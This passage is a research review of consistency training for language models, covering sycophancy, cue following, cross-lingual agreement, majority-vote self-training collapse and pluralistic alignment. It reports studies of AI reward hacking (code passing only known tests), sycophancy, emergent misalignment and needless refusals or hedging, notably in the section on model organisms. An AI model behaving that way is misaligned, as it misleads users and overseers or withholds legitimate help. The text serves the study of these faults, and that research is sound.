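Developers often reuse collections of demonstrations for years. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways in which these go stale. *Specification staleness* occurs when a developer changes the guidelines but the demonstrations still teach the old ones. *Capability staleness* occurs when a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, so training on them makes a better model worse. Using targets that the current model has just written avoids both problems. Irpan and colleagues argue that if a developer wants more direct refusals, fixed demonstrations preserve the earlier tone until someone regenerates them, while consistency training picks up the new tone from the model's plain answers.

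The claim about guidelines follows from how the method works, but it was not tested. The evidence on capability is mixed. Training Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. In the tests on harmful requests, however, Gemini needlessly refused fewer WildJailbreak requests when trained on answers from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, than when trained with BCT. Older answers may therefore do harm when they come from a model two years behind, but not from one a single generation behind. Fresh data did not guarantee success either, since DPO used fresh answers and still made Gemini more sycophantic.

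When many people and models write a dataset over several years, outdated demonstrations add to the disagreement between authors. BCT adds no new authors, but it cannot correct a standard that the model has already learned. If the model's answer to a plainly worded request follows outdated guidelines, BCT trains it to follow them in every framing. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained only on harmful requests that the model already refused when they were worded plainly.

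### Other internal targets

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two other parts of the network. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how much weight the model gives to each earlier word as it processes the prompt. The other method matches activations inside the feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each position separately. AttCT reduced one measure of sycophancy to about 2% of its original level, averaged over five models.

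They also applied consistency training to four more faults, including signs of frustration after a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers. BCT worked best when a fault developed over a whole response or conversation. Methods that match internal states were better suited to cues added to an otherwise identical prompt, but they made frustration worse.

Training against one fault sometimes affected another. In tests on Gemma 3 27B, BCT on jailbreaks lowered the sycophancy measure from 1.00 to 0.42. BCT against frustration reduced the average frustration score from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10, but raised compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. BCT on jailbreaks did not reduce compliance on the same test, leaving it at 51%. Irpan and colleagues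 had seen a large drop in a model of the same size and generation, so the benefit seems to depend on details of the training data and the test.

### Correct hints and new positions

A user who suggests an answer is sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, examined whether trained models can still benefit from correct hints. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the hint as without it.

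All four methods reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and added a hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. Afterwards, they followed both far less often, and the drop for correct hints differed from the drop for wrong ones by only −0.02 to +0.07. A model can minimise the training loss in any of these methods by ignoring the hint, so the training doesn't reward it for judging whether the hint is right. Adjusting the BCT targets to account for the hint's correctness mostly made the training less effective overall.

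The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth, and BCT made Llama slightly more likely to follow them. Rate matching on Llama was the least sensitive to position. ACT's weak result is predictable because its loss covers only the text after the hint. BCT's may partly reflect the training data, since Chua and colleagues' original recipe varied the hint's position.

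Five kinds of hint that were absent from training, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation, also kept more of their influence. Training seems to weaken, but not remove, the path by which a hint affects the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, to the values they had without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Consistency training can also make already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

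These experiments measure sensitivity to cues on questions that have correct answers, so they provide little evidence about contradictions between authors. BCT could even make such contradictions more frequent. For example, suppose a model has learned from the three authors whose majority views form a cycle, and infers from a prompt which of them to imitate. After a user says "I think a is above b", its separately sampled answers to the three questions form a cycle a quarter of the time (1 × ½ × ½). BCT would train the model to ignore the user's opinion as an irrelevant cue, which would make it less sycophantic but raise the rate of cycles back to the original one in three.

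Authors disagree on political questions, so a model should often treat opposing sides equally rather than give the same answer to both. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method that uses two rewards for paired political prompts, one for an even tone and one for being equally helpful. Training with only the tone reward led the model to hedge and refuse. With only the helpfulness reward, the model uncritically adopted whatever position the prompt requested, and it still treated the two sides differently. Using both rewards prevented the hedging and refusals as well as the uncritical agreement.

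### Majority answers across wordings

A reworded question has no plain version whose answer should automatically win. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, let the wordings vote. Their method works as follows:

1. The model labels each example under 4 to 15 different wordings of the instructions.
2. If more than half of the wordings produce the same label, that label becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, the procedure skips the example.
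3. Training makes the pseudo-label more probable under every wording.
4. A second loss pulls the output probabilities of dissenting and less confident wordings toward those of the most confident majority.

The researchers measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings give the same label. For an example with *V* wordings, of which *n*<sub>c</sub> produce label *c*, this is

$$P=\frac{1}{V(V-1)}\sum_c n_c(n_c-1).$$

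If seven of ten wordings give "yes" and three give "no", *P* is (42 + 6)/90, or about 53%. The study also measured the F1 score, which reflects how well the labels match the reference answers. The table shows results for the small model Qwen2.5-3B on some of the 11 datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest ending | 50.9% → 77.0% | 35.4 → 70.3 |
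| ANLI, round 1 | Does one text follow from another? | 52.3% → 78.9% | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | The same, with harder examples | 52.8% → 68.7% | 31.0 → 35.8 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense twice? | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |
| Average of all 11 | | 66.9% → 78.5% | 47.5 → 56.5 |

On the harder ANLI examples, agreement rose by 16 points, but F1 rose by less than 5. On WiC, the model became more consistent but slightly less accurate. Hejabi and colleagues found that the majority label was least reliable on the datasets where the untrained model was weak.

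The pseudo-labels account for nearly all of the improvement. Without the second loss, agreement rose by 11.7 points on average and F1 by 8.4, compared with 11.6 and 8.9 for the full method. An older method that pulls the answers to all the wordings toward their average, including the wrong answers, slightly reduced agreement.

The improvement extended beyond the training data. When the researchers trained the model on one dataset and tested it on the others, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations and F1 in 74. Training on only 5 or 10 wordings also generally helped with unseen wordings. However, all the wordings were ordinary templates from one collection, and the researchers did not test translations or wordings designed to mislead.

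The templates changed only the form of the task, so the experiment tested sensitivity to wording. On contested subjects, wording can also suggest the writer's views. People who write "death tax" tend to hold different views from people who write "inheritance tax", and a model may adjust its answer to match. A vote across the model's answers to such wordings would settle a political disagreement by how many phrases from each side the developer had included.

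### Consensus across languages

When a British user asks a model about literature, it may name Shakespeare if the question is in English and Cervantes if it is in Spanish. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) tried to reduce such differences with a method called C-3PO, described in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*. They removed any mention of a country from multiple-choice questions about everyday life, then put the questions to three models in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian.

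The answer the model gives in the most languages becomes the target, provided it appears in at least two languages and no other answer ties with it. DPO then trains the model to prefer this answer in all eight languages. If the model originally gave a different answer in a language, that answer becomes the rejected one for that language. The training data is also balanced so that examples from languages where the model rarely departed from the consensus are not outnumbered by examples from languages where it often did.

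They measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa, which treats each language as a rater and corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is how often the model gives the same answer in two languages, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is how often it would do so by chance, given how often it picks each option overall. A model that always chose option A would score zero. An invalid answer counts as disagreeing with every other answer, so a model cannot raise its score by failing to answer difficult questions.

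Across all eight languages together, C-3PO raised kappa by 0.07 to 0.10. Chance agreement was about 25%, so the probability that two languages gave the same answer rose from roughly 48% to 55% for Qwen, 56% to 61% for Llama, and 69% to 74% for Gemma.

A model can be consistent across languages and still give a Mexican user the typical American answer in all of them. Resck and colleagues therefore also assigned the user a nationality and measured how often the model chose the answer associated with that country. In another test, the questions themselves named a country, so they had reference answers.

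| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, no nationality given | 0.309 → 0.405 | 0.409 → 0.484 | 0.581 → 0.658 |
| Kappa, nationality given | 0.324 → 0.409 | 0.424 → 0.473 | 0.618 → 0.664 |
| Answer fits the given nationality | 42.4% → 43.2% | 49.9% → 43.1% | 58.4% → 55.9% |
| Accuracy, the eight training countries | 62.7% → 62.4% | 69.8% → 62.0% | 72.7% → 71.1% |
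| Accuracy, other countries | 59.5% → 59.8% | 62.2% → 56.7% | 65.7% → 63.3% |

Agreement rose in every model, but cultural accuracy did not. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, Gemma's fell slightly, and Llama's fell by 5.5 to 7.8 points on the three accuracy measures. A variant that skipped close votes and gave more weight to languages in which the model was more confident recovered most of Llama's losses without a significant change in consistency.

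After the training, agreement also improved in a new format, where the models answered the test questions without being given options. It rose in 29 of 30 comparisons, and 12 of those improvements were statistically significant. These comparisons used only 79 questions and the same eight languages as the training.

Models may well answer differently across languages because the text in each language has different authors. People who write in Greek, for example, describe different everyday lives from people who write in Korean. Resck and colleagues found some support for this when they extracted the models' provisional answers at each layer. Answers typical of the country associated with the prompt's language became more common in the later layers, as they would if the model inferred a likely author from the language. But the researchers did not control the training data, and consistency was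 also lower in languages with less text on the web, so gaps in that data could explain some of the differences.

If the differences do come from authors, C-3PO settles them by a vote in which each language counts once, however many people write in it. In about 9% to 23% of the training questions, depending on the model, four or fewer of the eight languages had chosen the winning answer. Resck and colleagues warn that such training could suppress legitimate cultural variation, and recommend using it only when the user's stated identity makes clear which culture's answer to give. Their own training questions specified no such identity, so the models learned to give one answer even where answers might reasonably differ between languages.

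## When consistency training makes a model worse

Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy with consistency training, but they started with models that usually answered sensibly when the user didn't suggest an answer. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, started with "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. Consistency training weakened some of the faults, but it tended to make sycophantic models more sycophantic.

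### The experiment

Africa and Mani trained four faults into seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each fault into each of the five smaller models five times, with different random seeds, and into each of the two 70-billion-parameter models once. This produced 108 organisms.

- *Reward hacking* means earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. These organisms learned tricks such as writing code that works only on the known test cases.
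- *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. These organisms learned to give subtly risky financial advice, then answered 56 open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
- A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that holds only in the training data. These organisms rated restaurant reviews after training on data in which the reviews that mentioned ambiance were positive.
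- For sycophancy, the organisms trained on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. They then often confirmed wrong answers too.

Each organism next wrote pseudo-labels for new prompts and trained on them. Africa and Mani compared five ways of producing these labels:

- Self-confidence: the model writes three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
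- Diverse decoding: the model writes three answers using different sampling procedures, and a separate model picks the best.
- Multi-view consistency: the model answers in three formats and keeps its plain answer if at least one of the others has the same meaning.
- Self-refinement: the model writes a draft and then improves it.
- Self-rewarding: the model scores its own answer from 0 to 5 and trains on the answer with the score in front.

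The other two methods, BCT and ACT, train a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. Africa and Mani call them regularization methods.

The effects varied so much between runs that the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Africa and Mani therefore relied mainly on sign consistency, the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent. A value near 50% would suggest no systematic effect. This measure ignores the size of a change. It also counts unchanged runs as not improved, so a value of 25% does not mean that the fault became more frequent in the other 75%.

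### Which faults grew and which shrank

The table combines all seven methods. The starting rate is the average before consistency training.

| Fault | Starting rate | Runs in which the fault became less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 (72%) |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 (63%) |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 86 of 173 (50%) |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 (25%) |

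The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but these counts add up to 682. The difference probably comes from BCT and ACT, for which the text gives 80 runs and the detailed results list 160.

For every fault except spurious correlation, chance alone would very rarely produce results this far from 50%. The statistical test treats all the runs as independent, but there were only 27 organisms for each fault and several methods were applied to each organism, so the results are somewhat less certain than the test implies. Some of the effects were also small. The five labelling methods reduced emergent misalignment by an average of only 1.8 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 4.2.

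BCT and ACT had much larger effects. Each cell below gives the share of 20 runs that improved, followed by the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the results for reward hacking and emergent misalignment remained significant, as did the ACT result on sycophancy. The BCT result on sycophancy could be due to chance.

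The large improvements may partly reflect damage to the models. Average accuracy on MMLU was 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The paper reports about 52% for the other five methods and describes the difference as a trade of capability for safety. A model that has lost most of its knowledge may also be unable to carry out a reward hack. The extent of the damage is uncertain, because another table in the paper implies an average of only about 33% for the same runs of those five methods.

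### Selecting the highest-scoring answer

A method that keeps the highest-scoring answer could spread a fault if faulty answers tend to score higher. Africa and Mani prove this for a model that writes *k* independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* shows the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a randomly chosen one, and its probability of showing the fault never falls as *k* increases. If η never rises with the score, both results are reversed.

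The proof starts from the fact that the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. If one answer scores at most *s* with probability *F*(*s*), all *k* answers do so with probability *F*(*s*)<sup>k</sup>, which is never larger. The probability that the selected answer shows the fault is

$$P(\text{fault in selected answer})=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\max(S_1,\dots,S_k))\big],$$

where *S*<sub>i</sub> is the score of answer *i*. When η rises with the score, a higher maximum raises this average.

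Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer has the fault 40% of the time. If the highest-scoring of three random answers is selected, at least one of the three scores high with probability ⅞, so the selected answer has the fault with probability ⅞ × 0.6 + ⅛ × 0.2 = 0.55. If the two fault rates were swapped, this probability would be 0.25. If they were equal, selection would not change the fault rate.

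The theorem applies to the labels, not to the model later trained on them. Developers can still use it as an easy check, because they can estimate η before training.

Africa and Mani estimated η by dividing answers into ten groups by score. The curves were mostly flat, with the fault rate usually varying by less than 10 percentage points between groups. For reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, it ranged from 47% to 56%, so selecting by score could hardly have moved the labels' fault rate outside that range.

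They also varied the number of answers for reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how much the rate of reward hacking changed after training.

| Method | One answer (no selection) | Sixteen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1% | −9.8% |
| Diverse decoding | −14.6% | −9.8% |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0% | −7.3% |

These must be relative changes, because a related test reports a 39% fall from the same starting rate of 22.78%. So the largest drop in the table is about five percentage points. Even so, the benefit remained without selection.

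The source of the labels seemed to matter more. In the related test, the researchers replaced half of the labels with another model's. Reward hacking fell by 39.0% when the replacements came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama without the fault, but by only 2.4% when they came from the stronger 70-billion-parameter model. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably a shift in the overall distribution of the training text, rather than the choice among answers to each prompt, but they acknowledge that they have not fully established the cause.

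### Self-training without selection

Africa and Mani tested this explanation with a control called greedy self-training. The organism writes one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and then trains on its answers without scoring or filtering them. They ran the control on four models with five seeds each.

| Fault | Runs that improved | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
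| Reward hacking | 70% | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 80% | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 30% | −0.7 |

Training a model on its own answers was enough to make it hack rewards less often. Greedy self-training did not raise average sycophancy, but most of the labelling methods did. Africa and Mani infer that selection or scoring contributes to the increase.

"Selection" strictly describes only self-confidence and diverse decoding, which pick the highest-scoring of several answers. Diverse decoding had the smallest effect on sycophancy of the labelling methods. Self-refinement and self-rewarding keep every prompt and change the text of the label.

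Africa and Mani point out that the comparison with the greedy self-training control is also confounded, because most of the other methods sample their answers with some randomness, which could itself affect the outcome. Multi-view consistency avoids this problem because it also uses greedy answers. It differs from the control mainly in discarding prompts on which the formats disagree. It raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did (*p* = 0.042), which is perhaps the best evidence that a consistency filter can entrench a fault. This evidence is still weak, because multi-view consistency was the only labelling method with a significant difference on sycophancy in five comparisons.

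In another test, an external reward model chose the best of several answers, a common training procedure called rejection sampling. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points.

### Models that were already sycophantic

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the models' starting points. If a model's answers are usually sound, making it consistent reinforces sound answers. The model organisms were already sycophantic, so the answers they trained on were often sycophantic too.

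This explanation is plausible for the labelling methods but less so for BCT and ACT. In the paper's example training pair, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the other prompt adds the user's wrong answer, 14. The plain prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so a correct solution should teach the model to correct the user. If training had damaged the model's arithmetic, the model might no longer be able to correct the user.

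The effect on sycophancy also depended on the starting model. Across the five labelling methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in organisms made from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, but fell by 0.2 points in those made from the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell in both, by 16.0 and 14.9 points respectively. Africa and Mani suggest that RLHF protects a model against the rise in sycophancy. They still recommend safety tests after consistency training, because developers may apply this training to a base model before RLHF.

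The base Llama model accounts for nearly all of the average rise in sycophancy. It rose by 19.8 points, while the average across the five smaller models rose by 4.2. If that average counts the five models equally, the other four rose by only about 0.3 points on average. The finding that labelling methods amplify sycophancy therefore depends heavily on one base model.

### Stable faults and larger models

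Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses faults that change from one answer to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. They compared the labels that the instruction-tuned 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models wrote for the same prompts. The two models' labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms.

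The results for the largest models complicate this account. At 70 billion parameters, none of the ten runs on reward hacking reduced it, and the average rate rose by 23.0 points. All ten runs on emergent misalignment reduced it, by an average of 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack rewards more coherently, which would make the fault more stable. They proposed this after seeing the result, and each group of ten runs came from two organisms, one for each version of the model. The reversal needs to be repeated with more seeds.

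All four faults were also artificial. A model that becomes sycophantic after 20 arithmetic problems may differ from one that becomes sycophantic through millions of human ratings. Language models judged many of the answers. The study did not test faults such as deliberate deception, and the faults it did test did not come from disagreement among authors. The experiments therefore show what consistency training can do to an existing tendency, but not whether it affects inherited contradictions in the same way.

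After consistency training, the average score on StrongREJECT, a separate test of how models respond to harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The main text describes this as more compliance with harmful requests, but an appendix describes it as a recovery of safety, so it's unclear whether the models became safer overall.

### Answers that never conflict

Consistency training can also harm a model that had no particular fault, because a model that always gives the same answer, or only noncommittal ones, rarely contradicts itself. The judge model that found a violation in nearly every full ruleset came close to giving a constant answer.

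As one safeguard, Pres and colleagues suggest also rewarding helpful and specific answers. This would discourage vagueness but not arbitrary rules. Suppose a model always says that the place whose name comes first in the alphabet lies farther south. It would give a definite answer to every comparison, reverse that answer when the names were swapped, and never produce a three-way cycle. But it would also consistently and wrongly say that the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, in Argentina.

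Pres and colleagues also warn that consistency constraints could harm performance on tasks where a model should adapt to context. They consider it an open question when the constraints make a model more reliable and when they make it too rigid.

### Prolonged training on majority answers

In practice, models have ended up giving the same answer regardless of the question after training for a long time on their own majority votes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the responses that matched the most common answer. Unlike ScPO, which ran for two rounds, this method updated the model and its votes continuously.

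Rewarding the model for consistent answers worked at first, and at its peak the model roughly doubled its original accuracy on separate test problems. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the performance of a model trained on correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with 1, usually alongside incoherent text. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because all the responses now agreed.

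A constant answer earns the same full reward as solving every problem, and on hard problems it may be much easier to learn. The training included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its weight was only 0.001. If the original model answered 1 to some problem once in a million responses, the penalty for always answering 1 could be as low as 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014, compared with a reward of 1.

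Other experiments have found similar failures. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-3B that gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated science problems. For one problem, it reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams in its written reasoning, then answered 0. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among a model's answers rose much faster when it trained on majority votes than when it trained on correct answers, but accuracy did not improve to match. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained with majority voting.

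A model can become confidently wrong well before it gives the same answer to everything. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, rewarding the majority answer to a prompt pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an answer that earns rewards on some problems can spread to others.

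*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall across methods that reward a model for agreement or confidence. It argues that all these methods sharpen the preferences a model already has. This helps when the model's confident answers tend to be correct, and fails badly when they don't. The timing of the collapse depended mostly on the original model and less on the details of the training.

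Several changes can delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept most of the gain by stopping early, using correct answers for just 1% of the DAPO problems to find when performance peaked. Training was also much more stable when the original model produced all the labels in advance, and the trained model performed about as well. Training only on the easiest third of the problems avoided a collapse for three passes through the data, though Shafayat and colleagues note it could still happen later.

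Training on small datasets was also less likely to end in collapse. A study by He and colleagues found that models could avoid it even when all their initial majority answers were wrong. Shafayat and colleagues think that a model with only 30 problems quickly settles on an answer to each and then has little left to learn from the reward. This prevents a single answer from spreading to every problem, but it does not make the answers correct.

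Later methods add further safeguards. TTRL-Guard, for example, is designed to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. He et al. found preliminary evidence that, in tasks where checking a solution is easier than finding one, a model can keep improving without collapse when the reward comes from checking.

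On contested value questions, developers have no known answers to help them decide when to stop training, and no easy way to check a solution. They could still notice if a model began to give the same reply to unrelated questions. They would find it harder to notice if the model became certain of the more common opinion on each question, because its consistency score would improve.

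## Which disagreements a model should settle

Consistency training can make a model's answers agree, but developers still have to decide when they should. The argument for resolving every contradiction that a model inherits from its authors has three premises:

1. Contradictory answers cannot all be right.
2. People need to be able to predict how a model will answer.
3. Judgments improve when someone revises them until they fit together.

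These premises are convincing for questions such as which of two places lies further south, but much less convincing for the questions that divide authors most.

### Facts, values and circumstances

Suppose one author writes that eating meat is wrong and another writes that it is permissible. If moral claims can be true or false, at least one of them is mistaken. However, nothing can settle their dispute the way an atlas can settle one about geography. Knowing that two answers cannot both be right gives a developer a reason to look for the wrong one, but it does not justify keeping whichever answer the model assigns a higher probability.

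Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. This suggests that a model should settle questions that have a correct answer and leave open those that have several reasonable ones.

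That policy causes problems when many people reject a well-supported fact. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* reports that five OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The paper classifies this as a breach of OpenAI's specification, under which models should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and notes that vaccine safety has become politically controversial. But controversy doesn't turn a medical question into a question of values. A model could write the essay on request and still say, when asked directly, that vaccines do far more good than harm. These responses would be compatible because writing an argument for someone is different from asserting its conclusion.

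Answers can also differ because users' circumstances differ. A model should suggest different menus to a vegetarian and to someone who wants to eat more meat. Pres and colleagues express this as a consistency relation, in which users with the same stated principles should get answers that agree with each other and satisfy those principles. When two groups' principles call for different behaviour, each group's answer should satisfy its own principles and not the other's, so that the model doesn't impose one group's values on another. Taken literally, this last requirement would penalise a compromise that both sets of principles allowed. Pres and colleagues add that users should supply their group or consent to its use, and that a model should not infer it from protected attributes.

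Predictability is a good reason to remove contradictions caused by irrelevant differences in wording, but a weaker reason to remove disagreement, because a model that always presents the same two positions is as predictable as one that always takes the same side. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) distinguishes predictability from reliability. Nobody can predict a model's exact output, because models choose their words partly at random. Brophy argues that developers should aim for responses that stay within set constraints across many kinds of prompt, and a model can do that without taking sides.

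### Three ways to preserve disagreement

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models that represent diverse values. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes it as a shift from eliminating disagreement to representing conflicting moral frameworks. Sorensen and colleagues define three versions:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
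- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a viewpoint that someone specifies.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose a woman asks whether she may keep her job rather than leave it to care for her sick father. In a hypothetical population, 60% of people think she may keep it and 40% think she has a duty to leave.

| Approach | Answer | What happens to the disagreement |
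|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains both positions and the reasons people give for them | Every user sees it |
| Steerable | "You should go" if she asks for an answer that puts family duty first, "You may refuse" if she asks for one that puts personal freedom first | Each user sees one side, by choice |
| Distributional | "You may refuse" in 60% of conversations, "You should go" in 40% | It shows only across many conversations |
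| Forced agreement | "You may refuse", every time | It disappears |

Two women who put this question to the distributional model would get opposite advice 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The model can also contradict itself in a way that nobody in the population does. Even if everyone would give a son and a daughter the same answer, a model that draws each answer separately will treat them differently 48% of the time. Answering both questions as one randomly chosen person would avoid this, but the advice would then depend on who was chosen. Forced agreement treats the son and the daughter alike, but users learn nothing about the 40% who disagree. The Overton model also treats the son and the daughter alike, and it presents both views.

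Sorensen and colleagues recommend matching a population's distribution of opinions for researchers who want to simulate a survey, and presenting a range of positions for advice. They warn that a badly chosen range can make weak positions seem as credible as strong ones. A model could state how much support each position has, but current models do this poorly. Steering a model toward particular viewpoints requires someone to decide which ones are acceptable, and a broad label can reduce a group to a stereotype. A model that matches a population repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

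Steering may look like sycophancy because in both cases the answer changes with something the user says. They differ in whether the user has asked for an answer from a particular viewpoint or has only mentioned an opinion. Training a model to ignore every stated opinion could therefore make it harder to steer.

Outputs alone may not show whether steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined how well models adopt an organisation's way of making decisions. In one domain, the models' final answers were about equally accurate, even though some models followed the intended process much more closely than others. Similarly, a model could give the answers a viewpoint requires in familiar cases without applying the viewpoint's reasons, and then depart from it in new cases.

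### Evidence of lost diversity

In his 2025 dissertation, Sorensen reports that current instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, reduces pluralism. The tuned models were harder to steer towards subjective judgments than pretrained ones, and their answers matched those of human populations less closely. On questions with many valid answers, they tended to repeat a few. The pretrained models, however, were worse at following instructions.

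These results do not show that consistency training causes the loss, because instruction tuning changes many things at once. Resck and colleagues' experiment with eight languages is more relevant. Training toward the majority answer made Llama-3.1-8B's answers fit users' stated nationalities less often, but it hardly affected Qwen2.5-3B's, so the loss is not inevitable.

Sorensen's remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on more than 40 datasets that require it to infer the range of answers to produce from examples. It improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism, which suggests that developers need not always trade one for the other. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present multiple perspectives directly, whereas an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used several models to represent different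 communities and another to summarise their views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that long conversational answers often include a few perspectives, so ordinary training may already help a little.

### Whether coherence improves judgment

The premise that revision improves judgment comes from reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method on which Betz and Richardson modeled their training loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out the main objections. Richard Brandt argued that people's initial confidence in a moral judgment is no evidence that the judgment is credible. If the starting points are bad, the method may produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out that the standard method would accept as a starting point even someone's sincere judgment that killing at random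 is morally required.

Defenders reply that the justification comes from the process of reflection. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, people only find principles that fit their existing judgments and resolve the exceptions. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other fields, and they may revise any judgment. T. M. Scanlon emphasises that people learn more about their judgments through this process. Someone who has gone through it usually has a more credible view than someone who has not, though a person who starts with monstrous views may still reach monstrous conclusions.

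This reply works well for a careful philosopher, but it offers little support for most consistency training. These methods compare a model's answers with one another and bring in no outside argument, so they are closer to the narrow version. Norman Daniels also required that background theories have support independent of the judgments they help justify. A model may struggle to meet that condition because it learns its moral judgments and its theories about morality from much the same text.

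Rawls suggested setting aside judgments that people make hesitantly. Critics object that this can discard the wrong ones. Someone with far-right commitments may feel some pull towards equality and liberty but have little confidence in either. Setting those judgments aside would remove the ones most likely to change that person's mind. Betz and Richardson's loop has a similar weakness. It builds its prompts from sentences to which the model assigns a high probability, so a minority opinion with a low probability would rarely serve as a premise.

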